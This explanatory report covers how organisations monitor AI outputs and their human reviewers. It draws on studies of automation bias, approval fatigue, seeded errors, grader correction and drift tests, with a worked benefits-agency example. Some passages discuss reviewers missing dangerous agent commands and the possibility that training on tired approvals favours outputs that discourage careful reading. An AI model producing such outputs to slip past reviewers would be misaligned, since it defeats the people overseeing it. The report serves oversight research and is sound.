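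Doctors who use language models show the same tendency. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

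A wrong answer is harder to resist when it comes with evidence that seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer.

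Most of those 17 cases involved sources that looked convincing. When physicians thought at least one source supported the system's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases. When they thought no source supported it, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25. The groups are small, and the wrong answers with plausible sources may have been more tempting in themselves. Still, an agency that adds links to official rules under each reply should not assume that its reviewers will catch more errors. A link to a real rule that doesn't apply to the enquirer could make a wrong reply more convincing.

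Some studies report far lower rates of harm, partly because they divide by a larger total. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists harmfully adopted wrong AI advice in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the rate when it was wrong was 10%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that medical experts dropped a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples, or about 7%, but that total also includes assessments where the advice was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

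A trial in real clinics found no sign of the problem. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a statistical classifier could not distinguish between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help and those of physicians who did not, so the physicians were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments. However, the trial did not plant any errors, so it did not test whether they would catch one.

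Automation bias also grows as outputs get harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A benefits official can look up a payment rate in seconds but may need half an hour to work out what a household with three incomes is entitled to. The AI is more likely to make an error in the entitlement calculation, and the official is more likely to miss it.

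### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

Approval fatigue can set in even if each request takes only a second. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, describe it as a core weakness of approving actions one by one. It also cites work by Google DeepMind, which expects attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately.

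Many users turn off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request, and some of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Reading each request carefully delays the work these users want to finish.

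Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, although they must still take over when it fails. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that developers may treat user approvals as evidence of success when training the next version. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training would favour outputs that discourage careful reading. They do not show that this has happened.

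The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In a 2025 study in a Lancet journal, Budzyń and colleagues measured how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to The Decoder, they tracked 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI for other examinations, and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to two of the researchers quoted on The Hospitalist's website, so inexperience cannot explain the drop.

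The researchers did not assign AI at random, however, and something else may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. An analysis that adjusted for age and sex still linked AI to lower detection. The study covers only one AI tool, and it measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they caught the tool's mistakes. But a doctor who has become worse at seeing adenomas will also find it harder to notice when the AI misses one.

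### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Even an attentive reviewer can make results worse by overruling a system that is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

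The result depended on whether the people or the AI did better alone. When recognising birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. A person made the final decision in almost all the experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

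Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern is the same with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of 1,955 measurements, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. AI agents also found the studies and extracted the data, and the three researchers made only small checks.

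These averages measure overall accuracy, and an agency might accept a few more small mistakes in return for catching an answer that would make someone lose their home. But the averages do show that adding a reviewer with the final say doesn't automatically improve results, so the agency needs to measure what its reviewers contribute.

### Measuring reviewers

The most direct way to measure reviewers' detection rate is to plant known errors (seeded errors) among the real cases and count how many they catch. Airports and radiology departments could do the same with test images, and Anthropic's experiment used one seeded error per person. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call these errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

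The benefits agency could seed its review queue with five wrong answers a day alongside the 200 real ones, which would add 15 minutes of reading. Staff review answers after the assistant has sent them, so the seeded ones would never reach an enquirer. After 20 working days, the staff would have read 100 seeded errors. If they caught 60, their hit rate would be about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. If four people shared the work equally, each would have seen only 25 seeded errors, and the interval for someone who caught 15 would be about 39% to 79%. A month of seeding can therefore measure the team's hit rate, but it's a poor basis for ranking individuals.

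The agency can now correct its estimate of the assistant's error rate. Suppose that in the same 20 days the staff flagged 44 of the 4,000 real answers, and a second official confirmed that 24 of those 44 were wrong. Dividing 24 by the hit rate of 60% gives an estimate of 40 wrong answers, or an error rate of 1%. Without the correction, the agency would have reported 0.6%.

This works only if the seeded errors resemble real ones. An answer that quotes a payment of £9,000 a week is easy to spot and would make the reviewers look better than they are. Past errors from the assistant are better material, but they don't include kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet. Seeding also means that reviewers see about seven wrong answers a day instead of two. If errors are harder to catch when they are rare, the hit rate for seeded errors will be somewhat too high.

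Double review requires no planted errors. Two people read the same answers without seeing each other's verdicts, and the overlap between their findings shows how much they missed. If the first finds *n*₁ errors, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them they catch again. If the first reader of the agency's 4,000 answers finds 24 errors and the second finds 20, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 40. Together they have found 32, so about 8 remain. The second reading takes another 200 hours, so the agency would probably do this only occasionally.

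The formula assumes that an error missed by one reader is no harder than usual for the other. When this isn't true, the formula underestimates how many errors both miss, as it does with Anthropic's figures. The testers stopped 143 dangerous commands and the automated check stopped 937, with 137 in common, so the formula gives a total of 978, of which both missed 35. There were actually 1,053, and both missed 110, because commands that got past the check were also harder for people to catch. Two officials with the same training will probably also tend to miss the same errors, and double review will then overstate the share of errors each one catches.

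Later outcomes can reveal errors that every reviewer missed. The agency could compare some of the answers its staff approved with the official decisions on the same people's claims a few weeks later. This works only where there is a decision. Someone wrongly told that they don't qualify may never claim, so the agency would have to contact a random sample of enquirers to find such cases.

### Why override rates mislead

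Organisations often track how often reviewers reject or change an output, known as the override rate, because it is easy to collect. But it combines correct rejections with false alarms, so it is a poor measure of either. Each of the three reviewers below has checked 1,000 outputs, 10 of which were wrong. Each has an override rate of 3%, the same as Claude Code users have for permission requests.

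| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 10) | Acceptable outputs rejected (of 990) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 21 | 3% |
| B | 3 | 27 | 3% |
| C | 0 | 30 | 3% |

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 3% to 1%, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest looking at other signs, such as whether reviewers spend more time on complicated cases and ask for more information when more is at stake. An official who approves a two-page answer in four seconds has not read it. But these signs are also indirect, since a slow reviewer can still miss an error.

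Reviewers may also be wrong to override an AI. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described a study in which radiologists gave too little weight to an AI that was more accurate than most of them. Using the AI made them more accurate when it was confident but less accurate when it was uncertain.

Chanda and colleagues avoid the problem by recording each physician's initial answer and reporting two rates. Physicians switched to the correct answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, and they kept the correct answer in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

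### Judging first, warnings and feedback

One proposed remedy is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 US physicians, who worked on diagnostic cases with a specially designed chatbot. Those who gave their own assessment first scored 82% on average, and those who saw the chatbot's first scored 85%, not a significant difference. The chatbot-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

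This does not settle the question for monitoring. The chatbot was at least as good as the physicians who used it, so following it usually helped, and the researchers did not plant errors to test whether physicians would notice them. They also found signs that the chatbot adapted its supposedly independent opinion to what the physician had written. People who judge first can still be misled by bad advice. All the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers.

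Writing their own answers also takes reviewers longer. If it doubled the time per case to six minutes, the agency's staff could review 100 answers a day instead of 200. They would then find more errors only if their hit rate more than doubled, which is impossible from a starting point of 60%. The agency could still use the method for a few complicated cases, where reviewers are most likely to defer to the assistant.

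Warnings about specific cases have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, who saw six ChatGPT recommendations, three of them with deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it cannot show which one helped. If the other models share the chatbot's mistake, a green light will appear next to a wrong answer, which could make reviewers less careful.

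Explanations alone have a weak record. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Explanations may work better if people find out afterwards whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included such feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.3), though the result is also consistent with no benefit.

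No study in that set compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. But feedback is easy to try, because the agency already knows the right verdict on every seeded error and could show it to the reviewer straight after the decision.

### Fewer decisions, rest and practice

If routine requests use up reviewers' attention, sending them fewer may make review safer. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even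 though some dangerous actions then went ahead without review.

No real people took part, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Finding out how many requests are too many would require measurements, such as how many seeded errors reviewers catch at different points in a shift. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend several ways to reduce the number of requests. Developers can define what an agent may do without asking, let software check whatever needs no judgement, and have people review a finished piece of work as a whole. Reviewing work as a whole resembles plan approval in Claude Code, where users object far more often. However, a person who reviews finished work cannot prevent an agent from deleting a file along the way, and a batch can become so large that nobody reads it properly.

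Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than having a person repeat all of it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although those studies may have differed from the others in other ways. At the benefits agency, software could compare every payment rate with the official table, leaving staff to judge whether the assistant had understood the enquirer's situation.

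Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks help with tiredness. If the fall from 17% to 5% reflects fatigue, shorter sessions would keep reviewers closer to 17%. But Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so rest alone would not have made them reliable. The agency could easily test rotation by comparing the hit rate for seeded errors in the first and last hours of a shift, then changing the length of the shift and comparing again.

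After the colonoscopy study, experts called for regular practice without AI to counter skill loss. This is a reasonable precaution, but the study does not show that practice would restore the lost skill, because the doctors were still doing some colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. The agency's staff could answer a few enquiries a week from scratch and then compare their answers with the assistant's. This would also show which staff could still do the job if the assistant had to be switched off.

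Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also want organisations to change incentives so that reviewers don't benefit from the output they approve or have to meet a target for the number of cases they clear. If the agency judges its staff by whether they finish 200 answers a day, they have a reason to approve the difficult ones quickly. If it publishes each person's score on seeded errors, staff may learn to recognise the seeded cases and read the others less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may use the data for performance reviews. They offer their proposals as an inventory to build on and have not tested them together.

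## Establishing what the outputs should look like

The error counts described so far depend on somebody knowing which answers are wrong. Before monitoring starts, the agency has to decide what to measure, what to compare the answers with, and what result to expect. The expected level of a measure is its baseline. Rao and colleagues list baselines among the gaps in current practice. Participants in their workshops also wanted "deviation thresholds", which are limits on how far results may move from the baseline before someone has to respond.

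### Choosing a measure

A system can score well on a standard measure and still be little use to the people who work with it. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a model that predicts which heart-failure patients will return to hospital. Its developers judged it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returns has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. The model's AUC met the usual standard, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk did not return. Staff soon ignore alerts that are usually wrong. The hospital's oversight committee discovered the problem by asking about the model's precision, which is the share of flagged patients who do return.

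Workshop participants also told Rao and colleagues about two common traps. The "streetlight effect" is measuring whatever is easy to measure. The agency's servers record response times automatically, but a fast answer can be wrong. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to improve their score on it. If the agency counts only wrong answers, the supplier could reach zero by having the assistant tell everyone to phone the office. The agency should also count how many people get an answer they can use.

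### Baseline period, acceptable range and subgroups

The agency could set its baseline from the 4,000 answers that staff read in the first 20 working days. If 40 are wrong, the baseline error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%. The period should include ordinary variation, such as the Monday rush and the days when payments arrive. It should exclude known faults, or the agency would treat a failure as normal.

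The agency also has to allow for chance. If 1% of answers are wrong, a daily sample of 200 will contain two wrong answers on average, and five or fewer on about 98 days in 100. Five wrong answers in one day are therefore no reason for concern on their own. Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable depends on the harm the errors do.

An overall average can hide a serious failure in a small group. Suppose 200 enquiries a day are in Welsh and their error rate rises from 1% to 20%. Another 38 people a day then get wrong answers, but the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.19%, which is within the baseline's margin of error. A random sample of 200 answers would include only about two in Welsh.

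In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this problem with simulated declines in the quality of a chatbot's answers. Li's monitor has a separate baseline for each topic and tolerates a drop of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, to allow for error in the baseline. When a mild decline affected only one topic, this monitor could detect it, but a version that pooled all topics never did. The agency should choose its groups in advance and limit their number, since each group needs its own human verdicts and adds another chance of a false alarm.

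### What to compare the answers with

The agency can choose among several standards.

| Standard | For the benefits assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | The official table of payment rates | They exist only for simple questions |
| Expert judgement | An official checks the reply against the rules | It is slow, and experts disagree |
| Later outcomes | The decision on the person's claim | They arrive late, and the advice may change them |
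| A previous version | Last month's assistant answering the same enquiries | It may have been poor too |
| Human performance | Officials answering the same enquiries | Someone still has to judge both sets of answers |

The agency can use officials' performance to decide what to expect from the assistant. If officials get 3% of enquiries wrong, an assistant that gets 1% of the same enquiries wrong is an improvement. But the comparison is unfair if officials handle only the difficult cases.

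### Fixed test questions

The agency can also write a set of, say, 300 questions, agree on the correct answers, and put the questions to the live assistant every night. Sending them through the public website means they pass through the same software as real enquiries. The questions stay the same, so a lower score cannot come from a change in what people ask. The test could reveal an unannounced update or a broken link to the payment table within a day. Because the assistant's answers to the same question vary, the agency should repeat the test several times before deciding what score is normal.

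Small faults can still go unnoticed. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic at first affected about 0.8% of one model's requests. At that rate, a fault would affect only two or three of the 300 questions, and the assistant might still answer those correctly.

Test questions also go out of date. When parliament raises an income limit, the stored answer becomes wrong, and an assistant that gives the new figure is marked wrong. People start asking about topics the questions do not cover. A supplier that knows the questions may improve the assistant's answers to them without improving its other answers.

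Some test sets are deliberately unrepresentative. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks AI-written sentences that explain why it recommends a title. Its test set began with about 900 explanations, about 54% of which human raters had failed. It included examples that experts wrote to cover known faults and borderline cases that a language model produced. Failures are far rarer in the system's ordinary output, but Netflix needed enough of them to measure whether its model graders would catch them. As Kong and colleagues point out, results on this set do not show how many bad explanations reach viewers.

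During its experiments, Netflix added about 300 newly rated explanations a week to keep up with its catalogue. Such additions make old and new scores harder to compare, so the benefits agency could keep a core set of questions unchanged and report the score on those separately.

### Outcomes that arrive late or depend on the advice

Officials may take six weeks to decide a claim, so the agency would learn in mid-July how well the assistant did in early June. Officials also tend to settle simple claims first, so the earliest results may make the assistant look better than it is. To avoid this, the agency could wait until officials have decided nearly all the claims from a given week before judging the assistant's work that week.

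A system's advice can also change the outcome it predicts. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that identifies people at risk of HIV infection so that doctors can offer them preventive drugs. If the drugs work, the people it flagged stay healthy, so the model looks less accurate the more infections it helps to prevent. Hospitals could withhold the predictions for randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy among them, but those patients might receive worse care.

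Conversely, a harmful model can look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer but now reserves it for those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it than slow-growing ones. The table shows the effect with invented figures for 100 patients with each kind of tumour.

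| Who gets radiotherapy | Fast-growing tumour: alive after six months | Slow-growing tumour: alive after six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 | 70 | 0.65 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 20 | 70 | 0.75 |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model's AUC can go up after a hospital introduces it, even though more patients die. Their proof covers a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. They also show that if a model's predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and after its introduction, it has not changed the outcomes and is useless for deciding on treatment. Accuracy therefore cannot establish whether a system helps people, and the hospital would have to compare how patients fare with and without it.

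### The Epic sepsis model

A developer's baseline can fail in use, as it did for a model that detects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a US supplier of health-record software, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers tested it on records from the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute reports that the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients; only 12% of those alerts were correct.

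Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic used the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although they miss some cases. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official US criteria and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

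Other hospitals had similar problems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined results for 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. But hospitals differed so much that this average is a poor guide to any one of them, so each needed to measure its own baseline. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

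In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's figures. The old version, which kept running without sending alerts, did worse at every site.

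However, the sites still needed different thresholds to catch 60% of sepsis cases. One had to send an alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert developed sepsis during their stay. The share fell to between 2% and 4% when the researchers counted every high score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours.

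The definition of sepsis was still imperfect. Wong and colleagues counted only patients whose doctors had ordered antibiotics and a test for infection, so they missed cases that nobody treated. An alert could also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would help the alert count as correct. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version came into use. Wong and colleagues did not examine whether the model saved lives. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

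### When experts disagree

Experts can judge outputs before outcomes are known, but they do not always agree. Two officials who read the same 200 answers from the benefits assistant may judge some of them differently.

| | Second official: wrong | Second official: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **First official: wrong** | 4 | 6 |
| **First official: acceptable** | 6 | 184 |

They agree on 188 answers, or 94%. But each of them calls 95% of answers acceptable, so they would often agree even if they picked the wrong ones at random. The agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap they close:

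*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here *κ* is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Of the 16 answers that at least one official called wrong, they agreed on only four.

A much lower percentage agreement can give the same kappa. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with human preferences in about 55,000 choices between two chatbot answers, and they matched in 68% of cases. If guessing would match half the time, kappa is also about 0.37.

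When two officials disagree, one may have been careless, or the rule may be unclear. The agency can ask a third official to settle each disputed case, then add the decision to its written guidance. Netflix gives its raters guidelines with borderline examples and has them write down a reason for every failure. These reasons make it easier to see whether two raters disagree about the facts or about the standard.

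### Correcting a model grader's error rate

A model grader can assess all 20,000 answers a day, but it misses some wrong answers and flags some acceptable ones. The agency can measure how often this happens by comparing the grader's verdicts with those of officials on the same answers. Suppose the grader flags 80% of wrong answers (its hit rate) and passes 97% of acceptable ones (its specificity, or one minus the false alarm rate). In April, after a rule change, it flags 5% of all answers.

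These flags include both real errors and false alarms:

flagged rate = hit rate × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (hit rate + specificity − 1).

The estimate is therefore (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or 2.6%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who developed it for disease screening.

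When errors are rare, a small mistake about specificity changes the estimate a lot. If specificity were really 96%, the estimate would be 1.3%, and at 95% it would be zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the agency had tested the grader on 200 acceptable and 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval would run from zero to about 5.6%. With 2,000 acceptable answers instead of 200, it would run from about 1.5% to 3.7%.

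But if officials read 2,100 randomly chosen answers and ignored the grader, the interval would be narrower, at about 1.9% to 3.3%. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark where people choose between two chatbots' answers. They also got more precise estimates from using human verdicts directly than from using them to correct a grader. On an easier benchmark, a grader did improve precision. Correction works best when the grader is accurate and about half the outputs are wrong, but few of the agency's answers are.

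The grader is more useful if the agency can apply one set of human verdicts to many months of answers. This requires the grader's hit rate and specificity to stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it uses GPT-5.4's measured accuracy on 164 pairs of reviewers' comments to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same principle as Kim's formula for sampled review. With a simple random sample, the calculation is:

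estimate = grader's rate for all answers + (human rate − grader's rate) in the sample.

Suppose the grader flags 5.0% of all answers and 5.1% of a sample of 2,000, and officials judge 2.7% of that sample to be wrong. The estimated error rate for all answers is then 5.0% + 2.7% − 5.1% = 2.6%. A refinement called PPI++ gives a poor grader less weight, so the estimate relies mainly on the officials' judgments.

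Prediction-powered inference needs fresh human verdicts when the true error rate changes. At the usual error rate of 1%, the grader would flag about 3.8% of answers, so the correction would be −2.8 percentage points. If the error rate rose to 10%, the grader would flag 10.7% of answers, and the old correction would give an estimate of 7.9%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 10%, as long as the hit rate and specificity had not changed. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations.

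Both methods treat the human verdict as correct, so the agency must still adjust for the errors its officials miss. If officials catch 60% of errors, the estimate rises from 2.6% to about 4.3%.

### When the grader's errors change

The Rogan–Gladen correction becomes inaccurate when the grader's error rates change. Suppose an update makes the assistant's wrong answers more convincing, and the grader now catches 50% of them instead of 80%. If 2.6% of answers are still wrong, the grader flags 4.2% of all answers. The old correction turns that into an estimate of 1.6%, so the agency would report an improvement that had not happened.

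*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a comparison in which this kind of problem reversed the result. A grader assessed biology answers from two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the grader could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same set of human verdicts, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. With separate human verdicts for each model, PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma first but put its lead at about 15 points.

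The error was so large because the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by hit rate + specificity − 1, known as Youden's *J*, and a small *J* magnifies any mistake in the numerator. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models. The benefits agency should likewise have officials judge a new sample after each update to the assistant.

The grader may also change, because it often runs on an outside supplier's model. To detect this, Li keeps a fixed set of answers with human verdicts and has the grader mark some of them again at regular intervals. Because the set is fixed, a lasting shift in the grader's marks means the grader has changed. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader, the method correctly identified the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the grader stricter instructions, it was right in 110 of 120 runs.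 However, if warnings about the assistant and the grader come close together, the method always attributes them to the grader, which could delay the discovery of a real decline in the assistant.

A fixed set also cannot show how well the grader handles new kinds of enquiry. *PromptOps* (2026) warns that a grader can stop agreeing with people as the conversations change. Netflix uses its weekly human ratings to check for this. If agreement falls too far, software revises the grader's instructions, and a person reviews the changes. Netflix also checks whether the grader rejects an explanation for the same reason as the human rater, because another model uses that reason to rewrite the explanation.

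## Testing whether outputs have changed

Once the agency has a baseline, it can check whether the assistant still meets it. A statistical test can help tell a real change from chance, but some of the most common tests don't measure errors. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift as one of the open challenges, and a participant in their workshops complained that uncertainty in monitoring results is "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

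### Changes in inputs, outputs and errors

The agency can look for changes in what people ask, in what the assistant replies, and in how often the replies are wrong. Any of these can change without the others.

| What happens | Enquiries | Replies | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament raises an income limit, and the assistant still quotes the old one | Same | Same | Rises |
| The supplier makes the replies shorter but equally correct | Same | Change | Same |
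| People phrase their questions differently but get the same advice | Change | Same | Same |
| Before Christmas, many people ask for their payment date, which the assistant nearly always gets right | Change | Change | Falls |

The new income limit does the most harm, but a program that compares this month's enquiries and replies with last month's would find no difference. This is a concept shift, meaning that the correct answer to the same question has changed. If only the questions change, it is a covariate shift.

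These categories may matter less for deciding when to raise an alarm than whether the change does harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that either kind of shift can leave a model's accuracy intact, and that needless alarms make a system slower and more expensive to run. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want hospitals to test separately for changes in the data and for declining performance. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

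### Comparing two distributions

Tests on enquiries and replies are popular because they need no human verdicts, so the agency could run them on all 20,000 replies every night. Lenders have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether their applicants have changed. They sort cases into groups and calculate

PSI = Σ (*p*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) ln(*p*ⱼ / *q*ⱼ),

where *q*ⱼ is the share of cases in group *j* during the baseline period and *p*ⱼ is the share now. If the shares are identical, the index is zero. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives a common rule of thumb: below 0.1 there is no substantial change, and from 0.25 the change is substantial. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2.

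These limits do not show whether a change is harmful. Suppose that households with several incomes normally send 10% of the enquiries and that the assistant gets 6% of those wrong and 0.44% of the rest. If their share doubles to 20%, the PSI is only 0.08, but wrong answers rise from 200 to about 311 a day. Suppose instead that questions about payment dates, which the assistant always gets right, grow from 10% to 40% of enquiries before Christmas. The PSI is 0.54, more than twice the limit for a substantial change, but wrong answers fall to about 133 a day.

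The index also depends on the size of the samples and the number of groups. If the agency sorts two samples of 200 enquiries into ten topics, the PSI will exceed 0.1 about one time in three even if nothing has changed. With 20,000 enquiries in each sample, a PSI of 0.002 is already statistically significant, though a difference that small has no practical importance. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for the index, so that users can test for drift without relying on a fixed cut-off. The index becomes infinite if a group is empty in one sample but not in the other, as happens when people ask about a new benefit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure, never exceeds ln 2 but is less sensitive to change.

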